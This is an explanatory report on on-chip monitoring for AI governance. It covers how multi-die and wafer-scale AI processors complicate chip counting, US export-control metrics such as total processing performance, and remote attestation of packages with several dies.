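# On-Chip Monitoring of AI Hardware Built from Chiplets and Wafer-Scale Parts

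## What AI processors are made of and what monitoring asks of them

On-chip monitoring is a proposed way to govern artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. A circuit built into an AI processor, or sealed in beside it, would produce signed records of what the processor is, where it is and how much it has computed. A government or a treaty partner could check those records without visiting the data centre. The proposal focuses on hardware because nobody can copy it the way they copy data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI processors are physical goods from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. High-end AI chips for data centres also made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

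Most of the proposals describe "the chip" as one sealed piece of silicon. This description fit most leading AI processors until about 2023, but it fits the ones now on sale poorly.

### From the transistor to the wafer

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern AI processor has tens or hundreds of billions of them, wired together to do arithmetic. Manufacturers make transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies.

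The machine that prints the circuit pattern limits how large a die can be. It shines light through a mask that carries the design, and the size of the mask determines how much of the design it can expose at once, as TechSpot explains. The standard exposure field on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). Engineers call this maximum area the reticle limit, "reticle" being another word for the mask. To make a larger circuit in one piece, a manufacturer has to stitch exposures together.

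A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too fine for a circuit board, so the manufacturer houses it in a package. A package may hold one die or several, and a die designed to work with others in the same package is called a chiplet. The dies often sit on an interposer, a layer that carries signals between them through much finer wiring than a circuit board's. AI processors also need memory close by, so their packages include high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the computing dies. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a current example, NVIDIA's Rubin, which has two computing dies with 336 billion transistors between them and 288 gigabytes of this memory. A buyer would call the whole package the chip, or the GPU (graphics processing unit, a kind of processor that AI developers adopted from computer graphics).

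Packages go onto circuit boards, boards into racks, and racks into data centres. Racks used to do little more than hold the boards, but in NVIDIA's flagship Rubin rack, the links between 72 GPUs are so fast that the GPUs behave as a single accelerator (a processor specialised in this kind of arithmetic). A few makers, including Cerebras, go further and use a whole wafer as one processor. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* gives the typical area of such a system as 73,062 square millimetres, which is slightly more than the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. The paper also says, more loosely, that a wafer is often tens of times larger than a conventional single-die design, which is a safer claim.

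### Why makers moved to several dies

The reticle limit seems to have been decisive for NVIDIA. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA (2024) gave the areas of its Volta, Ampere and Hopper processors as 815, 826 and 814 square millimetres, which is about as large as a die can be. Transistor counts still rose from 21 billion to 80 billion across these three generations because the transistors shrank. The next generation, Blackwell, has 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 square millimetres, split between two dies of nearly the maximum size. Each Blackwell die has roughly 30 percent more transistors than Hopper, and the rest of the increase came from adding the second die.

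NVIDIA describes the result as "two reticle-limited GPUs merged into one" in its slides and as "a unified single GPU" on its Blackwell architecture page. The link between the dies carries 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the GPU's bandwidth to other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between packages.

Smaller dies also cost less to make, even when the larger die would be well below the reticle limit. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest textbook model, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good, against 67 percent of dies half that size. The saving depends on testing the dies before assembly, because if a maker paired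 up untested halves, both would be good only 45 percent of the time, the same as for the single large die.

In a white paper on its chiplets, AMD (2024) lists this higher yield as the first advantage. It also lists the freedom to make each chiplet in the manufacturing process that suits its function and to mix chiplets for different products. AMD also acknowledges that moving data between chiplets is slower and takes more power than moving it within one die, and that packaging faults can cancel out some of the yield gained from smaller dies.

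Makers also pack silicon tightly after dividing it because moving data takes energy. According to SIGOPS, moving data across a wafer typically takes a tenth to a hundredth of the energy needed to move it between chips on a board. Makers also keep data close to where it is needed by putting dies in a shared package and building racks that work as one machine.

Designers who want more silicon than one exposure can print will probably keep joining dies. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the printing machines, has a newer generation called High NA that prints finer features but exposes a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the standard size. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most leading AI processors, announced a move to larger masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML and TSMC, 2026). The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s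 plan for bigger masks* reports that the aim is for High NA machines to print a die the size of today's largest in one exposure, which would restore the old size limit without raising it.

### Keys, signatures and roots of trust

The monitoring proposals all use the same few cryptographic tools. A secret key is a long random number that a device stores and never reveals. It is mathematically related to a public key, which anyone may have.

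A digital signature is a short piece of data that the device calculates from a message and its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from that message with the secret key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so if an owner can copy the key into a second device, the signature no longer shows which device produced it.

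A root of trust is the small protected circuit that guards the key and starts the device's security checks. When the device powers up, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware (the low-level software built into the device) before letting it run, and that firmware then checks the next piece. In AMD's designs, one "anchor" chiplet acts as the root of trust for the whole package, though other chiplets can also identify themselves and run their own checks.

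### What the proposals would have hardware do

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and about the firmware or software it runs. The technique is already in commercial use: Google relies on it to verify remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed using it to enforce export controls first, and later to let AI developers report large training runs credibly or to verify international agreements. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

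Location verification establishes roughly where a device is, in order to catch smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends starting with a version in which servers in known places "ping" the device and use the delay to calculate the farthest away it could be. The paper cites a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also starts from the problem that regulators have no reliable way to track where controlled chips end up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the idea has since reached Congress in the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that would require "chip security mechanisms" before export.

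Usage metering records how much computation a device has done. O'Gara and colleagues call it compute accounting and propose that the chip sign readings from its own meters, such as a count of clock cycles. These readings would support rules that apply to training runs above a certain size. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold.

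In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for technical proposals that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from export controls. In January 2024 CNAS published its first report on the subject, which centred on putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. CNAS thought that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

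In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, added two designs, which O'Gara and colleagues summarise. In the first, offline licensing, a chip needs a digital licence for a set amount of work. A meter deducts the chip's work from the licence, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another. The second, the "fixed set", is a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with each other.

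The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), appeared in August 2024. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), introduced the idea, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed it in detail. It is meant to help rival states reach agreements when they have no third party they all trust. Each accelerator would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly documented processor, and all the accelerator's data and instructions would pass through that processor. Its rules could change only when a quorum of authorised parties signed the update.

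CNAS and the flexHEG memo disagree about how much this hardware can do alone. According to CNAS, on-chip mechanisms need to be supported by a system that tracks who owns data-centre AI chips and, where required, by physical inspections. The memo argues that flexHEG would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even inspections. That would follow only if every high-performance accelerator had the mechanism and nobody could defeat it. Later work by the same group is more cautious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists location verification among the uses of flexHEG and accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security. It also allows several AI chips to share one enclosure, whereas the 2024 report gave each chip its own.

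### The owner as adversary

Commercial device security mostly protects an owner from outsiders, such as thieves, hackers or a rival who wants the data. For governance, O'Gara and colleagues instead describe a threat model "in which the users themselves could be attackers". The person with a reason to falsify a meter or copy a key is the buyer, who keeps the device in a private building and has plenty of time to take it apart.

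There are commercial precedents for guarding a device against its owner. Many multiplayer games rely on a security component in the player's computer to prevent cheating, which CNAS cites as one sign that much of what on-chip governance needs is already widely used. But someone who cheats at a game has little money to spend on it, while an AI company or a state might gain a decisive advantage from defeating the controls on its chips. CNAS says existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them in adversarial settings, because makers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Its second paper also notes that AI developers want stronger hardware security because they fear the theft of their models, and that much of the threat is the same. This shared interest may pay for some of the research, but the overlap is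 only partial, because a company protecting its own models does not need to guard against its own tampering.

How strong the protection must be depends on the owner. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a good deal but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

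Tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves a lasting mark, can be enough for the first two if inspectors visit occasionally. It does little to stop an owner who does not care about being caught. For that case, the flexHEG memo requires that any workable way around the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, also leave the device permanently unusable. No commercial AI processor was built to that standard when these proposals appeared.

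### Four jobs for one object

Any rule that relies on hardware must apply to some physical object, its unit of governance. That unit can serve four different functions, which the proposals rarely distinguish.

A chip can be the unit that officials count. US export controls apply to shipments of chips above certain performance levels, and a cap on the size of a computing cluster limits the number of chips in it. Officials can count chips without cryptography. They need only a definition of "chip" that leads any two people looking at the same crate to the same number.

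Attestation and location verification both rely on a key to identify the processor, but strictly they apply only to the component that holds the key. Timing a signed reply gives a server some information about where that component is. Whether the rest of the processor is with it depends on how the processor is physically built.

A barrier may have to enclose the processor and everything else that an owner could usefully probe or replace. The flexHEG enclosure therefore contains the accelerator's memory as well as the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues warn that larger enclosures complicate cooling and keep technicians from making repairs, and that even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt training across thousands of chips.

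A meter must sit where all the relevant work passes, or someone must add up the readings of several meters and make sure none is missing. A counter on a die records only what that die does, while a power meter on a rack measures the whole rack but can't separate one die's work from another's.

In a processor like Hopper, one die came close to doing all four jobs. Each package had one computing die, so counting packages also counted computing dies. A key on that die effectively identified the whole processor, and counters on it could register all the processor's arithmetic. Sealing was the weak point even then, because the memory was on separate dies. Still, the meaning of "chip" in a rule was fairly clear.

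In Blackwell and its successors, these jobs are split among different objects. A customer buys one GPU, but two dies do the computing, and a counter on one die doesn't record the other's work. The key could be on either die, on both, or on a separate component, while the most practical place for a seal might be around the package, the board or the entire rack. Software may treat a rack of 72 such packages as one accelerator, while customs would count 72 items, which contain 144 compute dies plus memory. A wafer-scale processor, by contrast, puts the computing power of many ordinary chips into a single object. When no single object does all four jobs, it is an open question how much attestation, location verification and metering can still establish, and which object a rule should name.

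## What counts as one chip

NVIDIA has counted the GPUs in its own racks in two ways. It named its Blackwell rack the NVL72 for the 72 GPU packages that NVLink connects. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that calling a two-die Blackwell package one GPU had been a mistake. From the Rubin generation on, the number in the name would be the number of reticle-sized dies, so the next rack, which also has 72 two-die packages, would be the NVL144. But in January 2026 Huang presented that rack as the NVL72, and NVIDIA now sells it under that name.

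Larger machines have the same problem. In 2025 NVIDIA also announced an NVL576 for a later generation, Rubin Ultra. The 576 in that name was the number of dies, with four in each of 144 packages. NVIDIA counts 576 GPUs in its current Rubin SuperPOD, a block of eight NVL72 racks, but these are packages, which contain 1,152 compute dies in total.

Uncertainty about what counts as one chip is a nuisance for a buyer. Under a treaty that capped clusters at 100 GPUs, the way GPUs were counted would determine whether a single rack was legal.

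### Dies, packages and devices

Other makers are no more consistent. Software also has its own unit, the "device", which programmers use to address an accelerator, and the maker decides how much silicon one device covers.

AMD's Instinct MI325X has eight compute dies stacked on four larger base dies, which handle input, output and cache, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory around them. The later MI350 series has eight compute dies on two base dies. Programmers normally see one GPU, but an operator can change a setting to make the package appear as eight. AMD's older MI250X had two compute dies and always appeared as two GPUs. Each node of Frontier, a US supercomputer, has four MI250X packages, which users program as eight GPUs.

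Google has moved from one device per package to two. Its TPU v4 (tensor processing unit, Google's own AI accelerator) had two processing cores on one die, which software could combine into a single device. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has two compute dies, each with half of the memory, and programmers see them as two devices.

Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two compute dies in a package, each much like the processor in the earlier 910B. Its software lists the dies separately, but Huawei named its CloudMatrix 384 system after the number of packages. The system has 768 dies.

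| Package | Compute dies | Devices programmers see by default |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell, Rubin | 2 | 1 (an operator can divide it into as many as 7) |
| AMD MI250X | 2 | 2 |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 1 (an operator can divide it into as many as 8) |
| Google Ironwood | 2 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 2 |

Rules should not be based on the number of devices, because in some products the operator can change that number without touching the hardware. Inspectors can count packages by eye, but neither the number of packages nor the number of dies is a good measure of computing power. A package may hold two compute dies or eight, and AMD's eight are far smaller than NVIDIA's two.

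### Total processing performance

US export controls avoid much of this difficulty by measuring how fast a chip is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which writes the controls, introduced the present test in October 2023 to replace more complicated criteria from 2022. BIS had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 criteria could train AI models nearly as well as the covered chips.

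The test is in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which covers "integrated circuits" with one or more digital processing units. In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out the entry in full. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. By the industry's count, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

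Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the speed for dense matrices. Makers often advertise a higher speed for sparse ones, where the hardware skips some of the zeros.

The wording that matters most for chiplets is that TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit". If there are n units, their TPPs simply add up:

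TPP = TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area "includes all die area of logic dies" made with "a non-planar transistor architecture", meaning transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Leading manufacturers have made their fastest chips this way for about a decade. Memory dies and logic dies made with older, planar processes do not count towards the area.

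A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The latest rule in the series, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary lists no change to the thresholds, so they still appear to be in force.

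Rubin is far above all of them. NVIDIA publishes a speed of 17.5 petaflops, or 17,500 trillion operations per second, in the 8-bit format FP8. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 for the package, or 70,000 for each die. NVIDIA's 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second gives the same TPP. NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaflops at 4 bits for running finished models, which would make the TPP 200,000, but that speed probably depends on skipping zeros, in which case it does not count.

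If both Rubin dies were exactly at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres, and no other die in the package counted, the performance density would be 140,000 ÷ 1,716, or about 82, compared with the highest density threshold of 5.92.

### What "integrated circuit" means

Rubin needs a licence wherever 3A090.a applies, whether the "integrated circuit" is the die (70,000) or the package (140,000). For weaker processors the choice can matter, and BIS uses the term in both senses. In its January 2025 rule, BIS describes a packaging company building an "IC" into a "packaged item", so the IC there is a die. A few pages later, it sets limits for the "final packaged IC". In a January 2026 rule, it excludes links to "other ICs on the same package" from one measurement, which implies that one package can hold several ICs.

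The reading that best fits treats whatever the exporter ships as the integrated circuit. A bare die counts as one integrated circuit if it ships alone, and the whole package counts as one after assembly. This is workable for customs, but the same silicon can have a different TPP before and after packaging.

### Why a split changes the total but not the density

Suppose a package has n identical dies, each with TPP T and area A. The package's TPP is nT and its area is nA, so its density is nT ÷ nA = T ÷ A, the same as for one die. Dividing a processor into more dies lowers the TPP of each die but doesn't change the density.

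AMD's MI325X shows why a density test is useful to a regulator. It performs about 2,615 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives the package a TPP of about 20,900. Each of its eight compute dies contributes about 2,600 and measures about 115 square millimetres, so each has a density of nearly 23. A die falls under 3A090.a by itself because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. If the only test were a TPP of 4,800, the dies would be outside 3A090.a until someone put two of them together.

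The result for identical dies does not hold for a package that mixes die types. The MI325X's four base dies do almost none of the AI arithmetic, but their area counts because they have non-planar transistors. At about 370 square millimetres each, they raise the total to roughly 2,400 square millimetres and lower the package's density to about 8.7. This is less than half the density of a bare compute die, even though the package computes exactly as fast as its eight compute dies together.

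In principle, a maker could exploit this by adding silicon that does little computing, but it would be expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of qualifying logic, or three and a half dies of the maximum size, to get its density below 1.6.

The density test also applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so a die below that is outside 3A090 however dense it is. Eight dies of 1,500 each would make a package with a TPP of 12,000, two and a half times the main threshold. The finished package would plainly be a controlled chip, but a company that exported the bare dies might not be exporting one.

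### The foundry rule

BIS tried to address bare dies in its January 2025 rule. Foundries, which make dies to other companies' designs, have to judge whether a die falls under 3A090 before they ship it, but BIS concluded that they often could not. A customer might misstate the chip's performance. The contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know what the finished product will be.

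Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It now found that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. In its example, a customer orders a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hires a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the thresholds. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical". A few months earlier, TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC die turned up inside a Huawei Ascend 910B.

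The rule shifts the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any advanced logic die a foundry or packaging company exports is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. "Advanced" here means made with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometre generation or later. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised supplies a datasheet or other attestation showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds. BIS began with 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet and Cerebras.
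- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation about the transistors. The first list had 24 such companies, among them Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself.

A package without high-bandwidth memory has a higher limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028.

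The transistor count covers every advanced logic die in the final package. For each die, the company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. The result may be much higher than the true number, which is acceptable because a die that passes on the high estimate would also pass on the true one. In borderline cases, the company can estimate the number from the design file instead.

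Transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, since two chips with the same number of transistors can differ greatly in speed. But the companies that have to apply it can check it. A foundry knows its own process and the area of the die, and a packaging company knows how many dies it put in the package, so neither has to rely on the designer's performance figures. TPP is closer to what BIS cares about, but a foundry usually has to get it from the designer.

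The rule also requires someone to vouch for the whole product at the packaging step. It doesn't combine transistor counts across packages, so two packages with 29 billion transistors each are both below the limit, even if a customer later mounts them side by side on one board.

BIS has since changed who can use these routes. "Authorised" designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the countries on two BIS lists, with no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, that agree to have the foundry report on them. This status was to be automatic until 13 April 2026, and after that to last only 180 days while BIS considered a company's application for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026.

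The November 2026 rule then made the presumption harder to overcome. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. Manufacturers of these chips would have had to rely on the transistor count, but for some designers a low count may no longer be enough.

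### Memory as a separate item

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave high-bandwidth memory its own paragraph, 3A090.c. It covers memory whose bandwidth, divided by the area of the stack or its package, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical stack covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its threshold is between 200 and 250 gigabytes per second. Each of Rubin's eight stacks supplies about 2,750 gigabytes per second.

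The control applies to memory on its own, including a stack permanently attached to a logic die that only controls the stack. It does not apply once the memory shares a package with a processor, if processing is the package's "dominant function". Memory shipped to a packaging plant may therefore need its own licence, but the same stacks do not need one when they leave the plant as part of a GPU.

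### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026, memory bandwidth became part of the test for which data-centre chips can be licensed for export to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export 3A090 data-centre chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and the exporter must meet a long list of conditions. For example, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's specifications. The November rule's summary does not list this policy among its changes.

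BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits. The H200, a single-die Hopper product, has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is only just within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

That second example is good evidence that BIS means the package. A limit of 21,000 fits the MI325X's total TPP but is eight times the TPP of any one of its dies. If BIS counted by die, NVIDIA's much stronger Blackwell B200 would also fall within the limits. Each of its two dies has a TPP of about 18,000 and access to about 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, both below the limits. The whole package, at about 36,000 and 8,000, is well above them.

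A new product with only one Blackwell die could fit under both limits. But BIS says in its summary of the rule that the policy applies to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which would exclude a new design.

BIS also defines its bandwidth measures in terms of the package. Total memory bandwidth includes memory inside and outside the package. Exporters must also state the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", the combined speed of its inputs and outputs, excluding links to other circuits in the same package. Interconnect bandwidth therefore includes NVLink but not the link between Blackwell's two dies.

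### Adding up TPP across many chips

When a rule limits the total TPP of a shipment or data centre, the definition of one chip hardly matters, because the sum is the same however the silicon is grouped. An NVL72 rack of Rubin GPUs can be counted as 72 packages with a TPP of 140,000 each or 144 dies with a TPP of 70,000 each, for a total of 10.08 million either way. BIS tells exporters applying for licences to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit in this way, according to a copy of its instructions that CustomsMobile dates to August 2026.

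The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its most ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, on such totals. The rule was meant to manage the worldwide spread of advanced AI models and large clusters of chips. It gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs or about 5,600 of its newer Rubins. A separate exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

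BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and, by its own account, never enforced it. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the scheme. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still has instructions for countries with "a per-country TPP allocation".

The same rule introduced a new total for data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Previously the controls had depended on where the hardware went. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export.

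One full Rubin rack has 10.08 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but a second would put a data centre over it. A data centre using H200s would reach the threshold at 758 GPUs. These figures would be the same if BIS counted dies.

The relevant boundary in this rule is the one around the data centre. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would treat those sites as one data centre, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

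## Attestation when one device contains several dies

Attestation depends on which die holds the key, although officials can add up the performance of a package's dies without knowing this. One circuit on one die produces the signature, so a verifier can learn about the rest of the package only what that circuit was able to check.

### How a single die attests

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. It is a good example because its specification is public. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, and its contributors include AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source body that now hosts the project, intends it for many kinds of data-centre chip, including GPUs. Version 2.0, released in July 2025, works as follows.

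In the factory, the maker burns a secret 512-bit random number into fuses, tiny links on the die that can be set only once. The root of trust derives a pair of keys from this number. It keeps the private key and sends out the public one, and the maker signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine device. The key pair identifies the device for the rest of its life.

At each power-up, the root of trust measures the first piece of firmware before running it. Measuring code means calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the code changes. Caliptra then follows a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. It mixes each fingerprint into a secret:

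secret₁ = F(secret₀, fingerprint of firmware 1, security state)

secret₂ = F(secret₁, fingerprint of firmware 2)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can compute secret₀ from secret₁. The security state includes whether debugging access is open. The code at each stage uses the new secret to derive a key pair for the next stage, and signs a certificate that lists that stage's measurements. It passes on the new secret but not its own. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key from the approved version, and its certificate shows the alteration.

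A verifier requests evidence by sending the device a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The device signs the nonce with its newest key and returns it with the certificates. The verifier can then reject a replayed answer because it would contain the wrong nonce. Many devices use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF, for this exchange. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its networking hardware supports, including those for fetching the certificates and measurements and for issuing the challenge. Caliptra can sign SPDM answers on behalf of other circuits in the same chip.

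Finally, the verifier traces the certificates back to the maker and compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved firmware should produce.

Operators can update some firmware without a restart, so Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record by hashing each new measurement together with the old record. If a device went from firmware A to a faulty version B and then to C, its current measurement would show only C, but its cumulative record would differ from that of a device that went straight from A to C. But the record resets at every full power-up, so an owner can clear the history by switching the device off and on.

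Caliptra also lets a device's owner, instead of its maker, certify the device's key. This helps a cloud company check its own servers, but a regulator who suspects the owner would have to insist on the maker's certificate.

### Three claims that a package can separate

For a single die, a successful check supports the claims that the device is X, that it runs firmware Y, and that it consists of parts A, B and C. The first claim holds because the key is in that die's fuses, and the second because the root of trust on the same die measured the code. The third needs no check because there is only one part, and the factory fixed its circuits during manufacturing.

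Even in ordinary computing, verifying a device's identity does not verify its firmware. Contributors to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards) point out that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate, because the certificate identifies the server but not the software on it.

An attestation from a multi-die package may not cover every die. If a GPU has two compute dies and only one holds a key, a valid signature shows that the die with the key is genuine and identifies the firmware it measured. The signature gives no information about the other die unless the signing die checked it.

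How much this matters depends on the rule. An official may need only a GPU's identity to recognise it as smuggled. If a rule requires approved firmware, the firmware claim has to hold for every die that runs firmware. Anyone adding up readings from several meters needs a complete list of the parts.

### Layers and composite devices

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) defines the terms usually used for these cases. In layered attestation, which DICE uses, each stage of a device's start-up measures the next. For example, a program in permanent memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system. However many layers there are, the verifier's trust always depends on the first.

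A composite device has several parts that each collect measurements and produce evidence about themselves. The verifier has to consider all of the parts before it trusts the whole device. The IETF gives the example of a large network router with several slots, where only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. This slot, called the "lead attester", gathers the other slots' evidence and adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole router.

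If the second die in a package can't measure or sign anything, the package is a single attester rather than a composite device, and the first die has to do the measuring for both.

RFC 9334 leaves open whether each part signs its own evidence and whether the lead attester judges that evidence or just forwards it. Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, sort out the possibilities. Their document is an IETF working draft, not an agreed standard. Three of their classes bear most directly on packages:

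| Arrangement | Who signs | What an outside verifier has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The lead reads every part's memory itself (class 0) | The lead | The lead sees what the parts really run |
| Each part attests and the lead forwards the evidence (class 1) | Every part | The signatures come from parts of the same device |
| Each part attests to the lead, which reports its verdicts (class 2) | Every part to the lead, and the lead to the verifier | The lead's checking software and its reference values |

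Class 0 would be the simplest arrangement for a package. It suits old expansion buses, where the main processor could read an attached card's memory directly and sometimes supplied the card's code. Richardson and colleagues warn that newer links such as PCIe work more like a network. The attached part may have its own firmware answering the lead's requests, and untrustworthy firmware could return the expected data regardless of what is in memory. So a lead die can attest to another die by reading its memory only if no changeable firmware on the other die controls what the lead reads.

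If every die signs for itself, the lead doesn't need access to the internals of the others. But two valid signatures prove only that two genuine dies exist, not that they are in the same package. The draft's notes on class 1 don't yet specify how to bind the pieces of evidence together. One option they mention is for the lead to send every part the same nonce and sign the collected answers.

Separate evidence from each die also makes reference values easier to manage. Suppose a package has eight compute dies and each may run any of three approved firmware versions. The package then has 3⁸ = 6,561 approved combinations, but a verifier that checks each die separately needs to list only the three versions. In practice a maker would usually keep all eight dies on the same version, so the benefit is greatest for packages that mix different kinds of parts.

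### What Caliptra specifies for several dies

The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* describes a demand for each chip to prove itself trustworthy "at an SOC or package level". (An SoC, or system on a chip, combines a processor with most of its supporting circuits.) This wording treats the package as a single unit, as does most of the Caliptra specification.

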